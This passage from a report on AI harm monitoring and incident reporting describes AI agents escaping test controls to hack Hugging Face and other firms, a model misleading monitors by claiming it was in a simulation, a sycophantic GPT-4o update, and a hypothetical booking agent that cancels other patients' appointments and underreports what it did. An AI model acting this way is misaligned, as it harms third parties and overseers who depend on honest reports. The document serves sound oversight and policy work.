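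Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts, and the team already knew about these four when it designed the search. A model used as a reviewer may also accept another model's explanation of its own behavior. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted that explanation.

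In July, Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had re-run parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed, and concluded that the models had tended to misread or ignore signs that the targets were real, and had recklessly pursued their task. In this case an easily counted event, a break-in, led investigators to a subtler problem, although Anthropic had seen milder forms of it before.

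Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described as the third in recent weeks. Meta likened it to the earlier cases (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026) and attributed the internet access to an error by its evaluation partner (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). The timing suggests that the earlier disclosures prompted Meta to look, but doesn't prove it.

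In September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May. Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security testing mishap, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the models reportedly retrieved no information. The public learned of the break-ins from the newspaper before Google confirmed them.

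Anthropic's and Google's incidents occurred in tests involving the same outside company, Irregular. This suggests an easy rule for future searches. When one customer of a testing company finds a fault, all its other customers should look for the same fault.

These events are good evidence that old records can contain serious incidents that nobody has noticed. They are weaker evidence that monitoring finds new kinds of harm, because OpenAI had just told everyone what to look for. They also happened in tests and other internal work, where Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards of its released products, so they don't show how often customers' agents do anything similar.

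### The over-flattering model of April 2025

Sometimes people notice a problem and the company releases the model anyway. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

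OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update came to be released. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. OpenAI relied on the good test results and user response, and released the update despite the testers' unease.

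The users' approval was poor evidence on this question because people tend to rate a flattering model highly. The testers' unease didn't have that flaw, but it wasn't quantified, and no rule specified what to do when experts were uneasy and the measurements were good.

Monitoring after release worked better. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

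### What detectors leave out

The main objection to the argument is that monitoring known harms can make unknown ones harder to find. Reviewers read the conversations that a detector flags, and engineers use their decisions to improve the detector, which then flags more of the same. Published reports follow the same categories. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations, surveillance and biological misuse, and the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. That should help it catch these kinds of misuse, but not harms outside the seven areas. Falling rates of known harms can also lead managers to think the product is becoming safer overall.

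Some harms never produce an event that anyone could flag. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million regular users raises their yearly chance of becoming seriously isolated from 5% to 5.5%. That would be 50,000 more isolated people a year. If every conversation were kind and sensible, a perfect detector would flag none, and reviewers of a random sample would approve them all. Few of the people affected would complain, because they couldn't know that the chatbot had made them more isolated. The same applies if a chatbot gradually weakens its users' ability to write or to judge evidence, or nudges millions of people towards the same opinions.

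Clio doesn't solve this problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it analyses only what people say in conversations, not what they do afterwards, and that it can miss misuse spread across requests to several models. Disproportion methods work only if people recognise a harm and report it.

Monitoring known harms is still worthwhile despite this objection, because fraud and abuse hurt people whether or not the work reveals anything else. But the objection weakens the case for relying on such monitoring to find all other harms. The four mechanisms are good at finding harms close to known ones, such as other activity by the same offenders or earlier cases of the same failure. To find slow and diffuse harms, the company has to look elsewhere deliberately.

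### Looking beyond the detectors

Four remedies have different blind spots.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Common problems that are visible in one conversation | Rare events, and effects outside the chat |
| Open-ended user reports | Problems that users notice and dislike | Harms that users enjoy, overlook or can't trace to AI |
| Surveys and field studies | Gradual effects on people's lives | Rare harms, and topics that nobody asks about |
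| Outside researchers | Questions that the company has little reason to ask | Patterns that only the company's own data would show |

**Random review** is the easiest to add, because the company may already be drawing random samples to estimate prevalence. Reviewers who check only for fraud are likely to miss other harms, so for part of the sample the company should ask them whether anything in the conversation could have left someone worse off. A team of ten that reads 500 random conversations a week will see a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000 about 26 times a year. Each reviewer will see it only two or three times, probably months apart, so the team has to pool its notes to recognise a pattern.

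**User reports** can arrive quickly, as they did in April 2025. They are most useful when people can describe a problem in their own words, because a thumbs-down doesn't explain what went wrong and a fixed menu lists only the problems its designers expected. A company can group the descriptions by topic, as Clio does with conversations, then check whether any topic is unusually common for one feature or version.

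**Surveys and field studies** are the only methods here likely to detect the rise in isolation. To distinguish 5.5% from 5% reliably, researchers would need to survey about 31,000 people who use the chatbot and 31,000 who don't. The two groups would also have to be otherwise alike, since lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot in the first place. A company could avoid that problem by giving a new feature to a random half of its consenting users and asking both halves the same questions six months later. A field study, in which researchers watch people use a system at work or at home, involves far fewer people but can suggest what to ask in the survey.

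Governments can do some of this without a company's cooperation. Stein and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau's survey of how businesses use AI, and note that UK law lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. They describe monitoring as a cycle in which a government requests one kind of data, analyses it and uses the results to decide what to request next. This suits the search for unknown harms, because nobody can list every question at the start.

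**Outside researchers** can study a harm even if it would embarrass the company or if the remedy would reduce use of its product. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. But independent researchers often have only public data, which may not resemble ordinary use. WildChat, a widely used collection, contains a million conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found that a large share of the requests were for image-generator prompts, unlike on Anthropic's own service.

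Researchers with access to internal records can do more. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement was useful even before METR published anything, because preparing the files led Anthropic to find its fourth incident.

If a company can adopt only one of these remedies at first, it should probably choose random review with an open question, because its existing reviewers can start within a week. A chatbot that many people confide in every day also needs a long-term survey, preferably one that begins before a major new feature launches, because nobody can measure afterward how users were doing without the feature.

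## Deciding what must be reported, and filing the report

When a company discovers that its model has caused harm or got around the limits placed on it, it may have only days to work out whether any law requires a report and to send one to an authority. The EU and California have different criteria for what must be reported, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the most detailed US federal guidance is voluntary. All of these rules concern what a model did. Separate laws govern reports about users, such as those sent to NCMEC.

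### The incident laws compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers above the same computing threshold, chiefly those with annual revenue over $500 million |
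| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
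| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Internal use | Disputed for models not yet released | Counts | Counts, under the same definition |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for companies with revenue over $500 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

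Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't specify a number of days, so companies that have signed the Code of Practice follow the Code's deadlines. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also applies when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed, so it can't wait for proof. Article 73 of the Act imposes a separate duty, with similar deadlines, for high-risk systems.

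Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out California's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
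- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's bill set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's definition.

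Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the Illinois law names development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin when a company deploys a model. A company operating in several states should take each deadline and recipient from that state's statute, since New York copied California's definition but chose a much shorter deadline.

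None of these duties applies to a company like the pharmacy, which builds on someone else's model. If the pharmacy's chatbot contributes to a death in the EU, the model's developer may have to report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The developer will probably learn this only from the pharmacy, so their contract should require the pharmacy to tell the developer within a day or two.

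### US federal rules

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. In mid-September 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hadn't already caused concrete harm. Some general laws can still apply. A publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information.

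The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 set a much lower threshold than the state laws. Under these practices, significant uninstructed actions that break an agent's limits are a control incident even if they harm nobody, and a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a near miss. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. A company may therefore have to find the cause of an event before classifying it.

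The agencies ask companies to notify the government and affected parties and to share information publicly. The White House went further that month, saying developers must disclose incidents immediately. But in early November, Hoefer described a reporting process that officials were still building.

### The Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past internal controls during a hacking test, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

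The wording of SB 53 helps explain the officials' answer. In ordinary language, OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the breach had no reported casualties. The deception category comes closest to fitting because it doesn't require injury. It has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but that might not have applied, since a test of hacking skill isn't obviously such a test. Officials would still have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

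The case led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company also remained legally exposed even though the case fell below the threshold, because California's attorney general later subpoenaed it over this and other incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

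OpenAI handled another event differently. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempt. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also hadn't reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

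The spokesperson confirmed only that there was no report, though Euractiv's headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules. The article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the duty narrowly, because the company reported only what seems to be its worst known incident. That inference is plausible, but it rests on only three cases.

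The table below applies the rules to these events, to a false police tip described later in this section, and to a hypothetical death. Except where a company or official has already acted, the entries are interpretations of the published definitions, and a regulator could disagree.

| Event | EU | California | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it; lawyers dispute whether it had to | Below the threshold, according to officials | Control incident |
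| Agents target RubyGems | No formal report; duty unclear | Probably not reportable | Control incident if the agents went significantly beyond their task |
| A model sends police a false tip | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| A customer dies after following the pharmacy chatbot's advice | Reportable if the advice contributed and the model has systemic risk | Not reportable | Not a control incident if the chatbot stayed within its limits |

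New York's answers should match California's once New York's law takes effect. The last row shows that California's law is narrower than the EU's even for deaths, because one person dying from bad medical advice involves no stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophe.

### What "serious" means

The dispute over the EU duty starts with whether the Act covers a model the public can't yet use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The analysis on 虎嗅网 describes the models that broke into Hugging Face as in internal testing and argues that this leaves a gap in the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,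 take the opposite view of the Hugging Face case but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

Article 55 gives some support to a broad reading, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It would be odd to require a company to manage those risks but not to report one that materialised. However, the article applies only to models that meet the definition, so this argument doesn't remove the exclusion, and a court may have to settle the matter.

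It is also unclear how much harm makes an incident reportable. The Act covers "serious harm to property" without giving a sum, and it doesn't explain when a breach infringes fundamental rights. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, so a signatory such as OpenAI can't dismiss a breach simply because nobody was hurt, but it still has to decide whether the breach was serious.

Whether the RubyGems case had to be reported depends more on what the agents did than on the definition. If they only fetched public information, there was no breach to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the event was probably a near miss, which the Act doesn't cover. If they succeeded, OpenAI may have had to report it within five days. OpenAI holds much of the evidence about what happened, and would also face the consequences if it showed a breach.

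A company that is unsure should usually report. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million for failing to file a required report, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time and perhaps prompts some awkward questions. The Commission also urged developers in early September to take reporting seriously. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

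If a company decides not to report, it should write down the facts it relied on, the definition it applied and who made the decision. It can then reopen the decision if new evidence arrives, for example from outside researchers.

### When an event happens, when someone detects it and when someone hears about it

In July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it, though most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

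The legal deadlines would not have counted this delay. California's deadline runs from discovery, New York's from the company's determination that an incident occurred, and the Code's from the company's awareness that its model was involved. A company that monitors poorly can therefore meet every deadline. Suppose one company detects an incident after 70 days and reports it 10 days later, while another detects a similar incident after 2 days and reports it 20 days later. Under California's 15-day rule, only the second company is late, although the authority received its report 22 days after the incident, compared with 80 days for the first company's.

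A report should therefore give the dates of the event, its detection and each notification, so that authorities can see whether the company was slow to detect the event or to report it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the average time to detection and bring in outside auditors or take similar steps when they miss them. But the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so a company that never finds its oldest cases will have a misleadingly low average. If it later searches its old records and finds them, its average will rise even though its monitoring has improved.

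The date of detection can also be ambiguous. A monitor may flag an event on Monday, an engineer may read the flag on Thursday, and a lawyer may conclude two weeks later that the event counts as an incident. A company could postpone New York's 72-hour deadline by delaying that conclusion. It should record the time of the first flag and set a limit, perhaps 24 hours from an engineer's first reading, for deciding whether the event might be reportable.

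People outside the company are often the first to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The federal practices therefore advise companies to set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report control incidents. A police department or a website owner should be able to reach someone on duty without opening a customer account.

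### From discovery to the final report

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code has an agent on the EU market that books hospital appointments. On 3 March, a user asks the agent for an early scan. The hospital has no free slots, so the agent uses a flaw in the booking system to cancel 40 other patients' appointments and books one of the freed slots for the user. One of those patients misses an urgent scan and becomes seriously ill. On 10 March, the hospital traces the cancellations to the agent and calls the developer.

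1. **Stop the harm and preserve the evidence.** Staff cut off the agent's access to the hospital and suspend automatic deletion. They copy the tool calls, permissions, model version, settings and hidden instructions to storage that the agent can't alter. They also record who opens the copies. If shutting the agent down would erase its working memory, they save that first, unless the wait would let more harm occur.
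2. **Reconstruct what happened.** Investigators match the agent's tool calls to the hospital's records, in a single time zone. The agent told its user only that it had found an appointment, so its own summary is no use for counting cancellations.
3. **Tell the people affected.** The developer gives the hospital a list of the cancelled appointments on the first day, so that staff can call the patients. This shouldn't wait for an explanation of the cause.
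4. **Send a first report.** The developer has 15 days from 10 March, so it must report to the AI Office by 25 March. If the patient had died and the developer knew this on 10 March, the deadline would be 20 March.
5. **Find the cause.** Investigators look for what prompted the agent to cancel appointments and, separately, for why nothing stopped it.
6. **Update the report.** The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved. If the developer sends the first report on 25 March, the next is due by 22 April.
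7. **Correct the fault and close the case.** The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If the developer resolves the incident on 1 May, it has until 30 June.

The fifth step usually takes the longest. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for tracing agent incidents to causes in the system itself (such as its training), its circumstances (such as the tools it could use) and errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). In this example, training may have rewarded completed bookings regardless of side effects, the flaw gave the agent access to other patients' appointments, and the agent may have treated the request for an early scan as permission to displace people. Fixing only the flaw would leave the other two causes in place, and the agent might do something similar at an airline.

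Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the task in a closed copy of the booking system and changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops cancelling appointments when its instructions forbid changes to other people's bookings, unclear instructions probably contributed. Each version needs many replays because the agent may behave differently each time. Early reports should label causes as provisional, since the first explanation can be wrong. Anthropic originally described its July break-ins as closer to an operational failure, then changed its view after replays like these.

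Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the wider risks. Repairing the booking software alone would not meet this standard, so the developer should also check whether the agent has displaced anyone at other hospitals. The federal agencies add that companies should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

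Few developers publish much detail about this work. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that about half indicated a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't check that from these documents.

### What belongs in the report

California's law specifies only four items for its reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These are enough to alert officials, but not enough to compare failures. Sidhu and colleagues propose a longer template, which supplies most of the fields below. The fields for notification, evidence and correction are additions to that template.

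| Part of the report | What to include | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Reporter, contact, incident number, and whether this is a first, follow-up or final report | First report, from the developer |
| Dates | Start, detection and end, each marked as known, estimated or unknown | Started 3 March (known), detected 10 March (known) |
| Notification | When the company told each affected party and authority | Hospital, 10 March |
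| Description | What the system visibly did, without explaining why | Cancelled 40 appointments and booked one |
| System | Model and version, intended and actual use, tools, degree of autonomy, safeguards | Booking agent with access to the hospital's calendar |
| Impact | Who was affected and how, counting users and non-users separately | 40 patients, none of them users; one seriously ill |
| Causes | Suspected technical and organisational factors | Flaw in the booking system; training under investigation |
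| Evidence | Which records exist, who holds them and what is missing | Tool calls from the developer; calendar records from the hospital |
| Correction | Each measure, the person responsible, the due date and how the company will test it | Block changes to other patients' bookings by 14 March |

Marking each entry as known, estimated or unknown lets a company file on time without pretending to be certain. A blank box for the number of people harmed could mean that nobody was harmed or that nobody has counted. Sidhu and colleagues suggest first asking only for what reporters can reasonably provide and leaving detailed technical information for later reports.

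The end date needs a definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template doesn't make clear whether an incident ends when the company repairs the system or when the harm stops. Their own template uses the date when the system returned to normal. For the hospital, that might be 10 March, while some patients wait until May for new appointments. A report should give both dates.

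Authorities also need a rule for counting repeated failures. The Anthropic model that submitted 20 visa applications in May and August could be counted as having caused one incident, two or 20. The Code allows a company to add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but the report should still state the number of events. Otherwise, a fault that occurred 20 times will look the same as one that occurred once.

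### GovAI's recommendations

Even a complete report is of limited use if the law doesn't require anyone to file it, investigate the event or pass on the lessons. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
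3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

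The events of 2026 support the second recommendation most directly. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered all began in tests, and whether the EU's reporting duty applies to tests can be disputed. A rule that applies only after release will not cover such failures, however much damage they do.

RubyGems shows why the fourth recommendation is needed. A website's owner can usually see the network address behind a request, but many customers of a cloud company may share that address. If agents carried a signed identifier that website owners could check, the owners would know whom to call. The fifth recommendation is also important because an agent that escaped its controls might drop the identifier, and investigators would then still need the developer's own records.

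GovAI notes that the investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Details of how they use it are unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether a lesson from one company reaches the others.

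*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Existing AI reporting rules are too new for either publication to show from experience that broader ones would prevent incidents, so the case for broader rules rests on recent events and on other industries.

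### Burden and noise from near misses

Near misses are the most contested part of the proposal. They can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But they warn that a wider reporting duty could burden both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to review every report.

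The reporting burden depends on the definition of a near miss. The Code's definition covers anything that might have become a serious incident but didn't. Read literally, this could include almost every blocked request for help with a weapon. Suppose a developer's monitors stop 300 out-of-bounds agent actions a week, and each report takes two hours. The developer would need 15 full-time staff to write the reports, and the authority would receive 15,600 a year from this company alone. A report about an agent that came close to shutting down a power station could wait behind thousands of trivial ones.

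The definitions also overlap. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident by the federal agencies' definition, but someone who thinks it fell short of the EU's threshold for a serious incident could call it a near miss under the Code. Authorities would have to agree on a category before pooling their figures.

A law could require individual reports only for events in which a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented a serious incident. Companies would submit the rest as monthly totals by type. If three of the 300 weekly events met that test, individual reports would take six hours a week. The totals would still show a sudden rise in attempts to get around a particular control. Companies could classify an embarrassing event as minor, so the authority should occasionally request a random sample of the events behind the totals.

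Voluntary channels can cover what a mandatory threshold leaves out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* discusses mandatory and voluntary reporting, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Voluntary reports are weak evidence of how common a problem is, because some companies report more readily than others. But they can alert everyone to a failure that nobody had thought to include in the law.

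### Candid reports and safe harbours

The most useful reports describe what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. As Hoefer points out, the same information could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late, disclose as little as possible and avoid naming a cause. Following this advice would weaken the parts of the report that other developers could learn from.

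A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects an organisation from certain consequences if it meets set conditions. For incident reports, the rule can reduce or waive the penalty for a violation that the organisation reports promptly and honestly. It can also stop people from using the report itself as evidence in court.

American aviation uses both. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. A separate law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Injured passengers can still sue and use other evidence.

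IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours so that developers don't incur liability by taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a financial incentive for a voluntary scheme, in which developers pay money up front and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

The main risk is that companies could use a report to escape responsibility. If the safe harbour stopped the hospital's patient from suing a developer that had filed a report, the patient would bear the loss so that the industry could learn from the incident. A narrower rule would protect the report's analysis of causes and leave the logs, emails and witnesses available to the court. It would also exclude companies that knowingly conceal facts, file late without good reason or fail to make the corrections they promised. This would reassure companies' lawyers less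 than full immunity, because a plaintiff who knows that an incident occurred can ask for the underlying records. GovAI recommends a pilot, which could show whether partial protection is enough to produce more candid reports.

The EU offers less protection than this. The Act requires authorities to treat the information they receive as confidential. The Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Neither protection prevents the AI Office from fining a company for a violation that a report reveals.

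## What a regular report should contain

In the fraud example, a service with 100 million conversations a week gives usable help with a fraud about 10,000 times a week, or roughly half a million times a year. Few of these conversations would individually meet a legal definition of an incident, so a regulator that received only incident reports would probably never hear of them. A regular report can give the total for such harms.

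A regular report also gives context that a report on a single event lacks. It shows how much people used the service, so readers can turn a count of harms into a rate and compare reports to see whether the rate is rising. Regular reports also cover quiet periods, and this record is most useful if the company includes how many agent actions its monitors checked and how long the monitors were off.

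### A one-page sample

The service's report for one quarter might look like this. All the figures are fictional, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Part | 29 June to 27 September 2026 | Previous 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Version 4.1 until 9 August (600 million conversations), then version 4.2 (700 million) | Version 4.1 |
| Amount of use | 1.3 billion conversations, 13 billion messages, 260 million agent actions; 10 million users in an average week | 1.25 billion conversations |
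| Kinds of use | Writing and study 45%, programming 20%, health 6%, money and law 5%, other 24% | Health 4%; the rest within one point |
| Help with fraud | 0.99 per 10,000 reviewable conversations (0.92 to 1.17), or about 123,000 in total | 1.10 (1.01 to 1.29) |
| Basis of the estimate | Reviewers found 5,368 frauds in a sample of 65,000 from 1.346 million flagged conversations, and 3 in a sample of 325,000 from the other 1.234 billion | Same definition and method |
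| Fraud detector | Sensitivity 91% (77% to 98%); false positive rate 0.10% | 89% (76% to 97%); 0.10% |
| Enforcement | Reviewers confirmed 74,000 fraud conversations and closed 18,000 accounts; they considered 40 referrals to the police and made 9 | 17,000 accounts |
| Appeals | 1,200 received, 1,000 decided, 110 successful | 1,100 received, 1,050 decided, 105 successful |
| Incidents | One: an agent deleted a customer's files on 14 July (detection 20 July, report to the authority 29 July) | None |
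| Near misses | 41: monitors blocked 29 actions and users stopped 12 | 35 |
| Changes to safeguards | Since 3 August, agents need a user's approval to delete files; no unapproved deletions in 500 replays. Fraud detector unchanged | None |
| Outside checks | An auditor relabelled 1,000 conversations from the flagged sample and disagreed on 21: 11 "frauds" looked harmless and 10 "harmless" ones looked like fraud | None |
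| Not monitored | 65 million conversations that contracts forbid staff to read; agent actions during a 17-hour monitor failure on 5 September (about 2 million); tone of voice in audio; copies of the model at a cloud company (volume unknown); long-term effects on users | Same, except the monitor failure |

### What each part helps people decide

A pharmacy that builds on the model can use the version dates to decide when to repeat its own tests. A regulator can see that the quarter's fraud rate combines results from two models and ask for a separate rate for each. Those separate rates would be rough, because the whole sample contains only three missed frauds.

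A breakdown of use by type shows who should pay attention. Health conversations grew from about 50 million to 78 million, so a medicines agency might ask for a row on harmful medical advice in the next report. The company also needs the figure for total use to make its own decisions, such as how many reviewers to hire.

The fraud rate helps managers and regulators decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Here the estimate fell by 10%, but the two ranges overlap, so the true rate may not have fallen and the company has no grounds for relaxing the safeguards. The report gives the sample sizes and the number of frauds in each sample, so a reader can repeat the calculation.

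Detector performance helps engineers decide what to fix. If the sensitivity is 77%, the detector missed about 33,000 frauds in the quarter, and catching more fraud should come first. If it is 98%, engineers would do better to reduce false alarms. The review found only three missed frauds, too few to tell these cases apart, so the next step is to review more unflagged conversations.

Enforcement figures show how often the company acts on the harm it estimates. Reviewers confirmed 74,000 of roughly 123,000 fraud conversations, so about 40% led to no action. A report that gave only the number of closed accounts, 18,000, would leave this out. Appeals can reveal accounts closed by mistake. The company reversed 11% of the closures it reconsidered, and a jump in that share would be a reason to retrain reviewers or rewrite a rule.

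The incident row should list the same reference numbers as the separate incident reports, so that the authority can spot a missing report or an overdue correction. Near misses rose from 35 to 41, which could easily be chance. If they kept rising faster than the number of agent actions, the company would have reason to limit what its agents may do.

Readers need to know how safeguards changed to interpret the rest of the report, since a new detector or rule can move several figures. This row also shows whether a fix worked. Finding no unapproved deletions in 500 replays means that the true rate in such tasks is probably below 0.6%, by the rule of three. A regulator could reasonably ask for more replays from a service whose agents take 260 million actions a quarter.

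Readers can use the outside check to judge how far to trust the reviewers' labels. The auditor's disagreements nearly cancel out, so they barely change the estimate. If all 21 disagreements had been frauds that reviewers missed, the number of frauds among flagged conversations would have been about a quarter higher.

The last row limits every claim above it. From it, a business customer whose conversations nobody is allowed to read can learn that it has to do its own monitoring, and a regulator can learn that it should ask the cloud company for figures too. The row also keeps readers from assuming that a harm is absent because the report doesn't mention it.

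### Two proposals for what to report, and to whom

Social media companies have published regular reports for longer than AI developers. Google published its first in 2010, on government requests to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports, but new voluntary reporting by the large platforms then fell steeply. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) recounts this history and draws six design principles from it.

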